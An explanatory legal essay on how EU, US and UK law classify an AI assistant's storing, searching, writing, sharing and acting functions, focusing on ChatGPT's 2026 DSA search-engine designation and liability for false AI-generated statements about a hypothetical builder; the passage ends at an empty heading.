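# How the law classifies an AI assistant that searches, stores files, writes answers and acts

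## What does an AI assistant do, and which law was written for each part?

An AI assistant is a single software product that answers questions in conversation and carries out tasks for its user. It is built around a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to generate more text. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known assistant, and Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude do much the same work. Two thirds of UK adults now use AI chatbots, according to *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) from Ofcom, the UK communications regulator.

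An AI assistant has five functions that matter to the law: it stores what users give it, searches the web, generates text and images, lets users share the results, and acts on other websites for them. Separate kinds of business used to do these things, and legislators in Brussels, Washington and London wrote their rules with those businesses in mind. A company that stores other people's files has different protections and obligations from one that publishes articles. When one product does both, the company behind it may have a defence to a lawsuit over some parts of a conversation but not others.

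### One conversation about a builder

Suppose a user has signed a contract for a new kitchen and is having second thoughts. The user uploads the contract to an assistant and asks whether the builder is reliable. The assistant searches the web and writes that a court once convicted the builder of fraud, although the builder has never been on trial. The user shares the chat with neighbours by link. The assistant then cancels the contract and pays another firm on the user's instructions.

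The builder has lost a job and some of their reputation in the neighbourhood, and the user may have broken a contract without a good reason. Both will want to know who is legally responsible. That depends on which of the software's functions they complain about, so it helps to see what the software does at each step.

Uploading the contract puts a copy on the company's servers. Software extracts the text and places it, or the passages that look relevant, in the model's input with the question. The company normally keeps the file and the chat so that the user can return to them. Many assistants also have a memory, which saves short notes (for example, that the user is renovating a kitchen) and adds them to the input of later chats. The system writes these notes in its own words, using facts from the user. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) point out in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT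 also holds custom GPTs, which are versions of the assistant that users set up for a particular purpose.

The model then determines whether the question needs current information. If it does, the model writes a search query and the software sends it to a search index, a constantly refreshed database of web pages. The index returns addresses and extracts, which the software adds to the model's input. This process is called live search. ChatGPT uses outside search providers and material that OpenAI's partners supply directly. According to a 2025 figure that Lorente and Gardhouse cite, ChatGPT searches for 46 percent of queries. Otherwise it answers from what the model learned in training, and a user who does not look for source links may not notice whether it searched.

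The assistant composes its answers rather than retrieving them. In AI search products, according to Gray and Block's *Beyond the Search Bar*, the model predicts the most probable text given the question and everything else in its input, with some controlled randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. The assistant can link to a retrieved page that a statement is based on, but usually nobody can trace a statement based on training to a source, because training compresses millions of documents into numerical parameters.

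The model may introduce errors at this step by combining facts from two pages, losing the context of a remark, or inventing something plausible. Gray and Block describe a case similar to the builder's. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, reportedly stated that the chess grandmaster Hans Niemann had admitted using a chess engine against Magnus Carlsen. Niemann had made no such admission and denied the accusation. The summary probably drew on remarks about online games he had played when much younger. The assistant could similarly attribute a conviction to the builder wrongly after reading about the real fraud trial of someone with the same surname, even if every page it read was accurate.

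Sharing is technically the simplest function. The company places a copy of the chat at a web address, and anyone with the address can open it. Some assistants also offer group chats, where several people and the assistant write in one thread. The neighbours see the user's question, perhaps some clauses of the contract, and the AI-written answer. The user chose to share the chat, but the company's software generated the damaging sentence.

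Acting looks very different to the user, but the model still only produces text. It writes an instruction in a fixed format, known as a tool call, that names a tool and the details to pass to it, such as the recipient and wording of an email, or an amount and an account number. Ordinary software around the model carries out the instruction and reports the result, and the model picks the next step. Some assistants instead use a web browser, clicking through pages designed for people. Lorente and Gardhouse think OpenAI is steering ChatGPT in this direction, towards a system in which users may stop visiting websites themselves. For the builder, this means that an error that would once have produced a false statement can now cancel a contract, with no further human decision after the user's instruction.

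### Why older law kept carriers, hosts, search engines and publishers apart

The law classifies online companies by who supplied the words, how much control the company had over them, and whether it knew what they were. The same considerations explain why a newspaper can be liable for printing a lie, while a telephone company generally isn't liable for a lie told by a caller.

The most explicit version is in the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which contains several safe harbours, rules that shield a company from liability for material other people supplied, often on conditions. According to the act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles, a safe harbour is for a company that handles users' information neutrally, by "merely technical and automatic processing". A company loses this protection once it plays an active role that gives it knowledge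 of the information or control over it, and never has it for information that the company itself provides.

The conditions for protection are stricter for services with more control over the material. A carrier, such as an internet access provider, is protected as long as it does not start the transmission, choose the recipient, or select or alter what passes through. A company that makes temporary copies to speed up delivery (a cache) must leave them unaltered and delete them when it learns that the original is gone. A host keeps material for longer and can look at it and delete it, so its protection depends on what it knows. It is protected until it learns of the illegal content, and after that only if it removes the content quickly. When the claim is for damages, it also loses protection if it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent. A host does not lose protection just because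 it indexes uploads automatically, offers a search box, or knows generally that some users store illegal content.

Search engines do not fit neatly into this scheme. They exercise a form of control by choosing and ranking pages, but other people wrote those pages. The DSA counts search engines as intermediary services, its term for services that carry, cache or store information supplied by others. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) observe in *The EU Digital Services Act* that the DSA does not settle which safe harbour, if any, covers them.

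The U.S. Congress drew similar distinctions in a 1998 provision that made it a crime to supply minors with harmful material online. Courts blocked the provision, but it is still in the U.S. Code, next to Section 230, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. It separately exempts telephone companies, internet access providers and "Internet information location" tools. It also exempts hosts and others who handle someone else's communication, if they neither select nor alter the content.

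Legislators had practical reasons for this leniency. A host that risks a lawsuit over every upload will delete anything doubtful, including much lawful speech. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius write that the European exemptions exist partly to weaken that incentive. Legislators also wanted online services to grow. According to the recitals, the safe harbours let many new services emerge and expand across the EU, and Congress wrote of preserving a "vibrant and competitive free market". If a company loses protection once it knows about bad material, it has a reason not to look for any. Both legislatures therefore added a rule that a company does not lose its protection merely by searching for such material and removing it in good faith.

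The protection for hosts assumes that someone else wrote the words. The injured person can't recover from the host but can still pursue the author, and the DSA's recitals state that users should answer for the illegal content they provide where the applicable law makes them liable. That assumption is harder to sustain when the assistant itself composes the sentence about the builder.

### Liability and safety duties

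Liability and safety duties both matter throughout this subject, and people often confuse them. Liability means being answerable in court to a person who was harmed. The builder sues over one sentence and the loss it caused, and a safe harbour, if one applies, defeats the claim. A safety duty is a company's obligation to a regulator to assess and reduce risks, whether or not anyone sues. In this case, the regulator would ask whether the company had examined how often its assistant invents criminal records, for example, and what it had done about it, rather than who should compensate the builder.

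A company might do everything a regulator asks and still produce the false sentence, because reducing risk does not eliminate errors. A company without a safe harbour is not automatically liable, because the DSA's safe harbours establish only when a company *cannot* be liable. The builder still has to prove a case under national law, for instance the law of defamation.

In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a label for search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) list the duties OpenAI now has for ChatGPT's search function, which are risk assessments, measures to reduce the risks, independent audits, access to data and transparency reports. These duties don't determine whether OpenAI has a safe harbour for a false statement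 about a builder. The Parliament and the Council of the EU declared them "independent from the question of liability" in the Digital Services Act's recitals. If a court treats the statement as OpenAI's own information, OpenAI loses the safe harbour but still has all of these duties.

### The three regimes

The Digital Services Act, an EU regulation of 2022 that has applied in full since February 2024, deals with both kinds of responsibility. It kept the safe harbours of a directive from 2000 and added safety duties that depend on the type of service. Every intermediary service has basic duties, such as providing a contact point for authorities. Hosting services, which store information supplied by users at their request, have more duties. Online platforms, which also spread users' information to the public, have more still, and very large platforms and search engines have the most. The act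 forbids any general obligation to monitor what users store or send. National regulators enforce most of the act, while the Commission directly supervises the largest services. ChatGPT is the first standalone AI service in that group, according to *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU digital rulebook* (Brandstätter and Tar, 2026).

Section 230 dates from 1996 and is almost entirely about liability. Its central sentence bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information supplied by "another information content provider", meaning anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. Unlike the European rule for hosts, the text does not make protection conditional on the company removing material once it learns of it. Exceptions include federal criminal law, intellectual property and certain sex-trafficking claims. The section's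 only positive obligation is that providers must tell new customers that parental-control tools are commercially available. No regulator supervises the protection as a whole. A company raises it when someone sues, and a judge decides whether it applies.

The United Kingdom's *Online Safety Act 2023* instead works through safety duties. Providers must identify, mitigate and manage the risks of harm from illegal content and from content harmful to children, with a higher standard of protection for children than for adults. Ofcom's *Overview of regulated services* lists three groups in scope: user-to-user services, where one user can encounter content that another generated, uploaded or shared; search services; and services that publish pornography themselves. Ofcom estimates that more than 100,000 services could be in scope. It enforces the act and writes codes of practice, which set out measures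 that providers can take to comply. The codes change over time. Murray, the responsible minister, laid a new code and four amended ones before Parliament (*Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, 2026), with measures that include technology to detect previously unknown images of child sexual abuse. A builder seeking damages for a false statement would have to rely on other law, chiefly defamation.

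### Where the five functions land

The table pairs each function with the older business it resembles and the category that legislators created for that business. It does not show whether an assistant fits that category, which is often disputed.

| Function | Older business | DSA | Section 230 | Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store | Cloud storage | Hosting service | Protects the company for files that others supply | No category for a private file |
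| Search | Search engine | Online search engine | Protects the company for pages that others wrote | Search service |
| Write | Author or publisher | No category | No protection for information the company helped create | No category, apart from pornography |
| Share | Social network, forum | Online platform, if it reaches the public | Protects the company for what users supply | User-to-user service |
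| Act | Agent, broker | No category | No category | No category |

The regimes also divide the product differently. The DSA divides it by service and classifies each service case by case, according to what it technically does. If only some of a company's services fall within the act, the rules apply only to those. If one product fits several categories, the duties of every category apply. An EU lawyer can therefore treat storing the contract and running the live search as two services with separate rules, even though the user sees one chat window.

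Section 230 applies to smaller pieces, because its test depends on who created each item of information. In the shared chat, a court could protect the company from liability for the user's question but not for the assistant's reply.

The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* classifies whole services. A feature that lets users encounter each other's content can be enough to make a service user-to-user, whatever proportion of the content passes through it and even if nobody has used it yet. There are exceptions, including for email and comments on the provider's own material. A regulated user-to-user service that includes a public search engine is a "combined service" and must also meet the duties for search services. Two assistants could therefore write the same false sentence about the builder but fall into different UK categories because only one offers group chats.

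## Is an assistant that searches the web a search engine in EU law?

The European Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA) on 31 August 2026. The EU's legislators had settled the DSA's text in 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The classification is easy to defend when an assistant searches the web before it answers, but harder when it answers from what the model learned in training. Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission's decision covers answers drawn from training.

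### The definition, part by part

Article 3(j) of the DSA sets four requirements for an online search engine, and *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes the definition in full. The service must be an intermediary service. It must let users enter queries to search "in principle, all websites", or all websites in one language. The queries can be on any subject and take the form of "a keyword, voice request, phrase or other input". The results can come "in any format", as long as users can find information in them about what they asked for.

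An assistant easily meets the requirement about queries. A typed question is a phrase, a spoken one is a voice request, and a photograph of the kitchen contract would be some other input. A small complication is that users must enter the query in order to search, and someone who asks whether a builder is reliable may not have a web search in mind. The model determines that a search is needed and writes the search terms. Lorente and Gardhouse still count this as search, since the assistant interprets the question as one that calls for looking things up. That seems right, but it also means that a request to shorten an email is not a search query, even though the user types it into the same box.

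The words "in principle, all websites" exclude an assistant that searches only a bank's help pages or a law firm's files. ChatGPT does not reach every website either, because publishers can opt out of OpenAI's crawling. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that "in principle" allows for such gaps and that Google has them too, citing an estimate that it indexes about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages. The definition also does not require a search engine to run its own index, so getting results from other search providers does not exclude ChatGPT.

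For assistants, the most important phrase is "in any format". Marco Bassini of Tilburg University, who is sceptical of the Commission's decision in some respects, accepts in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* that a search result can be a summary instead of a link. Google and Bing already put AI-written summaries on their results pages, and both are still considered search engines.

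This phrase has limits, though, because a format is how a result looks, not where it came from. If the assistant invents the builder's conviction, no website contains it, so it is odd to call that sentence the result of searching websites. The definition fits a faithful summary much better than a mistaken one, even though mistaken summaries are the reason anyone would want to regulate the assistant.

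EU legislators returned to the question in the AI Act, a later regulation on AI systems. The relevant passage, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 119* page, describes a chatbot that searches in principle all websites, adds the results to its "existing knowledge", and generates "a single output that combines different sources of information". This closely matches live search. Such a chatbot can be a search engine under the DSA, which courts and regulators should interpret in a technology-neutral way.

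Recitals are not binding by themselves, and this one is in a different act from the one it interprets. But the same two institutions adopted both acts, so a court would probably take it seriously. Under its wording, AI systems can be intermediary services "or parts thereof", and a chatbot is a search engine "to the extent that" it searches. Both phrases allow for a product to be a search engine only some of the time.

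### Answers that involve no search

Lorente and Gardhouse would also include answers that the model gives from training alone. They argue that a model trained on much of the web can respond to questions on almost any subject, as a search engine can. They cite research finding that a model recalls many simple facts through something close to a linear transformation of its internal representations. They conclude that the parameters work somewhat like an index, and that users get the same service whether an answer comes from a web search or from training. In their view, excluding answers from training because of how the software produces them would put form over substance.

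I̶t̶ is a weaker claim than their claim about live search, and they put it more cautiously.

The definition requires searches of websites, but a model without live search visits none, so it cannot find a page that changed yesterday. It is like a person who has read a whole library and answers from memory rather than searching it. An encyclopaedia meets the same need as a search engine for many questions, but it is not a search engine. Recital 119 does not support classifying such a model as a search engine either, since the chatbot it describes starts by searching.

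The DSA's rule for counting users supports the same conclusion. Under Article 3(q), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, a person is an active recipient of a search engine if they have submitted a query and "been exposed to information indexed and presented on its online interface". The definition of a search engine in Article 3(j) does not contain the word "indexed", but its use in Article 3(q) suggests that legislators assumed a search engine would have an index. Live search uses an index maintained by outside providers. For answers from training, Lorente and Gardhouse have to treat the model's parameters as an index, and they warn that a rigid reading of the word would undermine the purpose of the act. They may be right, but that is as much a reason to amend the word as to ignore it.

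They have a better argument for counting everyone who uses ChatGPT. Every user has access to the search function, and the model determines when it runs, so nobody can neatly divide users into searchers and non-searchers. The argument doesn't depend on any analogy between parameters and indexes. But it fits poorly with Article 3(q), because someone who saw only answers generated from training data in a given month saw no indexed information.

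*Searching for Answers* (Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi, Verfassungsblog, 2026), published six months before the Commission's decision, argued more generally that the Commission should look at what a service does for its users and disregard the technology behind it. As a precedent, it cited the Commission's December 2025 decision to fine the social network X €120 million, which took a "functional approach" to who counts as a service's provider. That decision shows how the Commission likes to reason, but it concerned a different term, and at the time no court had interpreted Article 3(j) for generative AI.

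The Verfassungsblog article also relies on economic research in which users of AI chatbots clicked through to websites 95.7 percent less often than users of traditional search, which threatens publishers. The article treats such harms as part of the legal test, on the view that the Commission designates services because they pose systemic risks. But under the DSA the number of users triggers designation, and the duty to assess risks comes afterwards. The figures show that assistants compete with search engines and may do similar damage to publishers, which is a good reason to want assistants regulated but doesn't help much in interpreting Article 3(j).

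### What kind of intermediary is a search engine?

The remaining requirement, in the definition's opening words, is that a search engine must be an intermediary service, and it causes the most trouble. Bassini objects in Il Sole 24 Ore that the DSA covers only intermediaries, which supposedly have no editorial responsibility for the material they handle, whereas a generative model composes most of what it gives the user. For Bassini, the hard question is where compiling other people's material ends and editorial work begins. If the assistant's work is editorial, it falls outside the definition, whatever format its results take.

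Bassini reads the designation as a sign that the Commission regards generating answers as something a search engine can do. He finds some merit in that view and does not conclude that the Commission was wrong, but he points out that legislators chose these categories before generative AI mattered much to how people get information.

The objection is strongest for answers from training, where there is no identifiable third party for the assistant to connect the user to. In live search, the assistant does connect users with websites, even if it rewrites everything it finds. Neutrality also matters in the DSA mainly as a condition of the safe harbours. A company could handle material too actively to qualify for a safe harbour and still run an intermediary service, with all the safety duties that go with it. On that reading, Bassini's point is a stronger argument against OpenAI's protection from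 lawsuits than against the designation.

Recital 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) lists carriers, caches and hosts as the three kinds of intermediary. The act places online platforms among the hosts but does not assign search engines to any of the three, which makes this question harder to judge.

According to Lorente and Gardhouse, the Council of the EU proposed to list search engines separately and give them the safe harbour for caches, but the final act did not include the proposal. They infer that legislators meant search engines to fit into one of the three existing kinds of service. It is just as possible that the negotiators couldn't agree and left the problem to the courts.

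Whether a search engine counts as a carrier, a cache or a host affects what it is liable for. The safe harbour for carriers fits badly because it excludes services that select the information they transmit, and a search engine mostly selects information. The safe harbour for caches might cover an extract copied from a web page, but not a rewritten answer. A search engine that fits none of the three categories has the duties of an intermediary without any safe harbour.

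Lorente and Gardhouse think that search engines are hosts because they store users' queries to improve and personalise results, and users implicitly ask for this by using the service. They add that several passages of the DSA deal with platforms and search engines together, including the guidance on counting users. The Verfassungsblog article makes a similar argument about stored feedback.

Even if search engines are hosts, the safe harbour for hosts covers information that a user supplied and asked the company to store, which for a search engine is the query. OpenAI would be protected for the user's question about the builder, which nobody is likely to sue over. But the web pages came from people who never asked OpenAI to store anything for them, and the model wrote the answer. So a court could accept that ChatGPT is a search engine and a host, and still find that the safe harbour doesn't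 cover the sentence that lost the builder a job.

### The designation of August 2026

The Commission did not need to resolve any of this to impose the strictest safety duties on ChatGPT. Those duties apply to search engines directly, whichever kind of intermediary they are, once they have an average of 45 million monthly active recipients in the EU. Search engines have to publish their own numbers at least every six months. OpenAI's rose quickly:

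| Six months ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| 30 September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| 31 March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| 30 September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The figure before these was 11.2 million, Search Engine Land reported. When OpenAI passed the threshold in autumn 2025, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that language models could fall under the DSA but that this needed analysis "on a case-by-case basis", according to GDN Online. The analysis took most of a year. The Commission based its decision on the figure of 159.1 million users, which put ChatGPT above Bing (119 million) and well below Google Search (364 million).

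These numbers cover only people who use the search features. The latest comes from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page, where the company says it counts recipients of "our online search features". Since even this narrow count was more than three times the threshold, the Commission could leave open whether people who only chat with the model also count. The answer could decide whether a smaller assistant qualifies as very large. An assistant with 60 million EU users, of whom 30 million see search results in a typical month, would be very large on the count that Lorente and Gardhouse prefer, but not on OpenAI's.

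The European Commission starts from companies' own figures but reserves the right to question their methods. Dividing users by function does not guarantee that a company will avoid designation. The Commission's list of supervised services gives two figures for the fashion retailer Zalando, 74.5 million users for its retail business and 26.8 million for material from third parties. Only the first is above the 45 million threshold, but the list still includes Zalando as a very large platform. A service can leave the list later, because Article 33, as reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, requires the Commission to end a designation after a full year below the threshold.

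The European Commission has published only a very short explanation of its decision. *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* is a brief notice that links to a longer press release. There, the Commission describes ChatGPT as an AI system that responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and concludes that it is therefore "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". It does not explain what ChatGPT is a hybrid of. Lorente and Gardhouse use "hybrid" for a combination of search engine and online platform, but the Commission named only the search engine.

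Tobias Mast, a German researcher, thinks the classification is defensible. In *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* (2026), he adds that its consequences will depend on how the Commission applies it, because ChatGPT works differently from a traditional search engine.

Vermeulen and Lemoine note that OpenAI and the Commission had already treated ChatGPT as an ordinary search engine under the DSA since 2024. The decision moved it to the highest tier. The law firm Burges Salmon argues in *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* that the same reasoning applies to other assistants with live search, because the Commission looked at what the service does, not what its provider calls it. Such assistants would have only the ordinary duties if they had fewer than 45 million EU users.

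OpenAI's risk assessment must cover whether ChatGPT spreads illegal content or has negative effects on minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections or public security. OpenAI must also undergo annual audits and have a compliance department that is independent of its other operations. Researchers vetted by regulators can request internal data to study these risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine mention that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Researchers could investigate ChatGPT's citations in the same way.

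Two of the duties fit an assistant awkwardly. OpenAI must publish a searchable archive of advertisements, but it started showing advertisements to some European users only in August 2026. Very large services must also offer at least one version of their recommendation system that is not based on profiling users. Bassini asks in Il Sole 24 Ore when a chatbot can be said to have a recommendation system. If adapting an answer to a user's earlier conversations counts as recommendation, the duty could affect much of how the product works.

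The Commission supervises compliance together with Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, because OpenAI has its EU establishment in Ireland. Fines can reach 6 percent of a company's annual worldwide turnover, but they tend to take a long time. The Commission designated the shopping site Temu in May 2024 and fined it €200 million two years later, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

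The European Commission gives OpenAI four months from notification to comply with the new duties, "i.e. by January 2027". Press reports give earlier dates. Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* puts the deadline at the end of November 2026, and PPC Land puts it at the end of December. In early December 2026, OpenAI is therefore still preparing, and nobody outside the company and the regulators can yet judge how it understands its obligations.

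The decision itself would help, but the Commission had not published it when The Next Web's *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (2026) appeared on 4 September. Publication can be slow. In July 2026 the Commission's list still marked the WhatsApp decision as unavailable after six months, and the Temu decision after more than two years. OpenAI could also challenge the designation in the EU courts, as Amazon and Zalando did with theirs, but there are no reports so far that it has.

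The search-engine label can also benefit a company. In July 2026, the Commission decided that chatbots with search functions can qualify for access to Google's search data under the Digital Markets Act, a separate law on the market power of large technology companies. According to Search Engine Journal, the chatbots must meet the act's own definition of a search engine. But Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI might one day face the act's obligations for dominant companies, since those apply to search engines and not to generative AI as such.

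### How much of ChatGPT does the designation cover?

On the narrowest reading, the new duties apply only to the search function. The Next Web, summarising reporting by Politico, gives an example from a local election. If a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates, the answer should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about which of them to vote for may not. This reading fits the way OpenAI counts users, the words "to the extent that" in Recital 119, and the DSA's practice of treating each service within a product separately.

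On the broadest reading, the designation covers everything in the product. The Commission designated "ChatGPT", whereas OpenAI reports its numbers under the name "ChatGPT search". Vermeulen and Lemoine observe that the decision does not appear to separate the product's functions. Bassini observes the same but leaves the question open.

The name alone proves little, however, because the Commission has previously designated products by name when it had only one feature in mind. Vermeulen and Lemoine give the example of Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not its messaging. In January 2026 the Commission also designated WhatsApp a very large online platform, relying on a figure of 51.7 million users. PPC Land notes that these were users of Channels, a feature for broadcasting to followers. Private WhatsApp messages are different because the sender chooses who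 receives them, and under the DSA information reaches the public only if it is available to "a potentially unlimited number of persons".

If the Commission treats ChatGPT as it treated WhatsApp, it will adopt the narrow reading. But the two products are built differently. WhatsApp separates channels from private messages, and users know which they are writing in. In ChatGPT, the same model writes answers in the same thread whether or not it has searched the web first.

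Suppose the assistant searches the web for the user who is worried about the builder, and writes that the builder has a conviction for fraud. The user asks what to do, and the assistant recommends cancelling the contract, without searching again. The extracts from the earlier search are still in the model's input, and the advice depends on them. It is hard to see why the safety duties should apply to the accusation but not the advice. Applying them to the accusation only when the model looked it up seems just as strange, since an accusation based on the model's training data can do the builder the same harm.

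Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that OpenAI may have to assess the risks of the chat function even if it is not part of the search engine. Article 34 of the DSA requires a very large search engine to assess risks from the design and functioning of its service "and its related systems", and the chat function is arguably such a system. The European Commission's release lends this some support, because it mentions powers to investigate the functions behind each service and "any related system". So does another recital of the AI Act, which, in the version on DATUREX's *Recital 118* page, places AI models that a company embeds in a designated search engine under the DSA's rules on managing risk.

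This argument is good enough, in my view, [sic]

 to bring in the language model, because the model writes the search results and nobody could assess their accuracy without examining it. It is less convincing for conversations that have nothing to do with search. A system has to be related to the designated service, and the risk that somebody becomes emotionally dependent on an assistant over months of conversation is difficult to connect to web search. Christel Schaldemose, who helped negotiate the DSA in the European Parliament, complained to Politico that such risks fall outside its strongest obligations.

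Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Commission could learn a lot about ChatGPT even if the argument about related systems failed. To assess how the search function affects elections or the variety of news people see, OpenAI would have to explain how the model selects, ranks and cites its sources, and how its training influences this. So the dispute over scope matters less for false or one-sided information than for harms that come from the conversation itself. According to The Next Web, the Commission's first formal request for information should indicate how broadly it interprets its own decision.

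### Why the Commission did not call ChatGPT a platform

The Commission could have designated ChatGPT a very large online platform, the category for social networks and marketplaces. The Next Web argues that this would have given OpenAI the safe harbour that shields hosts from liability. ChatGPT's answers might then have looked like other people's material that OpenAI merely stores. The Commission has not confirmed that it reasoned this way. Its release explains why ChatGPT is a search engine and does not discuss the platform category.

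The worry is reasonable but somewhat exaggerated. A designation does not confer a safe harbour, because the DSA keeps safety duties separate from liability. A court would still have to decide who supplied the sentence in dispute. OpenAI could be a platform for material that its users publish and still be the author of what its model writes. The search-engine label raises the same problem, since a search engine is also an intermediary by definition. If Lorente and Gardhouse are right that search engines are hosts, both labels lead to the same safe harbour. But a platform designation would have given OpenAI an official document to cite in court, in which the Commission described ChatGPT as a service for spreading other people's information.

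Another explanation is that most of ChatGPT does not yet meet the definition of a platform, according to Lorente and Gardhouse. Users can share a chat by link, but ChatGPT has no public directory or feed where strangers could come across it, so Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that shared chats do not reach the public in the required sense. They think the custom GPTs that users publish do qualify, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people use them. The definition also excludes services where spreading information to the public is only a minor feature that cannot work without the main service, and OpenAI could try to rely on that exclusion.

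For search, by contrast, OpenAI had itself published a figure of 159.1 million. Article 33 allows the Commission to use other information when a company's numbers are missing or doubtful, but the Commission would have had to collect and defend that information. Lorente and Gardhouse wanted ChatGPT to have the duties of both categories, and the Commission can still add the platform label if sharing becomes a larger part of the product. Neither label describes ChatGPT's function of supplying its own content, which João Pedro Quintais of the University of Amsterdam, cited by The Next Web, compares to publishing.

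## In Europe, who is responsible for what an assistant stores and what it writes?

The Commission's designation determines which safety duties OpenAI has, but it won't help the builder win a lawsuit. Under EU law, the outcome of a lawsuit depends largely on who supplied the information the builder objects to. An assistant company has a good defence for files that its users upload but a poor one for sentences that its model writes. Much of what an assistant stores mixes users' material with the model's writing, which makes it harder to decide who is responsible.

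### How a host loses its protection

A host keeps the safe harbour in Article 6 of the DSA as long as it removes or blocks illegal material "expeditiously" after learning of it. The act sets no fixed deadline. A court can still order the host to take material down or stop it from reappearing, so the safe harbour matters most when the injured person wants money.

Hosts often learn about illegal material from complaints, which Article 16 requires them to accept electronically. The complainant must explain why the material is illegal, give its exact location (normally a web address), provide a name and email address, and confirm that they believe the complaint is accurate. The host must acknowledge the complaint, decide on it promptly, and tell the complainant the outcome and how to challenge it. A complaint gives the host legally relevant knowledge only if a diligent company could tell that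 the material is illegal "without a detailed legal examination".

For a false accusation, that condition can be hard to meet. Suppose the user, not the assistant, had written that the builder was a convicted fraudster, and had shared the chat. OpenAI could not tell from the message whether the claim was true. It might keep its safe harbour if the builder only denied the claim, but would probably have to act if the builder attached an official certificate showing no criminal record.

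Article 7 protects a company that runs voluntary checks only if it does so diligently and in good faith, and the company must still act on what it finds. Article 8 bans general monitoring duties, but the law still allows orders about specific material.

These rules suit a host that pays little attention to what it stores. An assistant, however, extracts the text of the kitchen contract and can summarise it clause by clause. A host does not acquire knowledge just by indexing uploads automatically, and a court would probably treat the model's processing the same way, because no person has learned anything. But if a user uploads stolen customer records and the assistant replies that they look stolen, the company's own software has described the illegality in writing, and the company would find it awkward to argue that it had no way of knowing. The DSA has no rule for this situation.

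### Files, chats, custom assistants and shared links

An uploaded file is the simplest case. When a user uploads a contract and asks OpenAI to keep it, OpenAI stores it much as a cloud-storage company would. Storing the file makes the assistant a hosting service, but not an online platform, because the file stays private.

The safe harbour covers the user's questions in a saved chat but does not clearly cover the model's replies, even though the company stores both in the same thread at the user's request. Memory notes are harder to classify, because the facts come from the user but the system selects and rewords them. If the user calls a builder a crook and the system saves a note that the builder has a fraud conviction, the company's software has turned an insult into a factual claim. Hardly anyone but the user will see the note, so a dispute is more likely once the assistant relies on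 it in a later answer, such as a draft review.

A user who sets up a custom assistant writes its instructions, chooses its name and perhaps uploads reference files. OpenAI hosts all of this, and once the user publishes the assistant, that part of ChatGPT starts to look like an online platform. Responsibility for what the assistant writes depends on where the damaging part came from. Suppose a competitor of the builder publishes an assistant for finding tradespeople and instructs it to warn everyone that the builder has a conviction for fraud. When the model repeats this allegation, OpenAI can reasonably argue that the competitor supplied it. OpenAI can't argue this if the competitor asked only for helpful advice and the model invented the conviction.

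Sharing a chat by link does not usually make the service a platform, because readers depend on the user to send them the address. A group chat is also private if a person decides whom to let in. If the company put popular chats in a feed or let search engines index them, strangers could find them, and the company would find it much harder to deny that it ran a platform. As a platform, it would have to provide an internal appeals process for its moderation decisions, for example, and give priority to complaints from officially approved organisations.

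Sharing also raises the question of whether the assistant's reply becomes the user's information. If the user copied the reply into a Facebook post, Facebook's owner Meta would be hosting something a user supplied and would have the safe harbour. OpenAI could argue for the same protection when the user presses its share button, since the user selected the chat and asked OpenAI to make it available.

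But Meta did not write the sentence. It would be strange if a company could avoid responsibility for its own words because a customer used a button the company provided. It would be more sensible to keep the company responsible for composing the claim, while the user may also be responsible for spreading it.

### Stored personal data after *Russmedia*

The hosting defence is weaker if the stored material contains personal data. In December 2025 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, decided *Russmedia* (C-492/23), a case about a Romanian classified advertising site. Somebody had posted an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it less than an hour after she complained, but other sites had already copied it.

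The judges held that Russmedia had duties of its own under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, because it published the advertisements for its own commercial purposes and its terms allowed it to reuse and change them. Such a company must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as details of a person's sex life, before it publishes them. It must then check whether the advertiser is the person the data is about. If not, it must refuse to publish the advertisement unless that person has given explicit consent or another exception applies. It also needs security measures against the copying of these advertisements. It cannot use the hosting safe harbour against a claim that it breached these duties, and the judges did not regard the checks as general monitoring.

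*Russmedia* concerned the directive from which the DSA took its safe harbours, but the DSA, like that directive, leaves the GDPR intact. It is uncertain how far the ruling extends beyond advertising sites. A public directory of custom assistants is fairly similar to an advertising site, because the company publishes other people's entries and benefits commercially from them. If somebody built a custom assistant around intimate details of a former partner, the company might have to catch it before publication. A private upload is much less similar, because the company does not publish it.

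*Russmedia* would be of limited use to the builder. The checks it requires concern other categories of data, and the GDPR covers criminal convictions in a separate provision. The GDPR also protects only natural persons, so a building firm that traded as a company could not rely on it.

### Why there is no safe harbour for a company's own words

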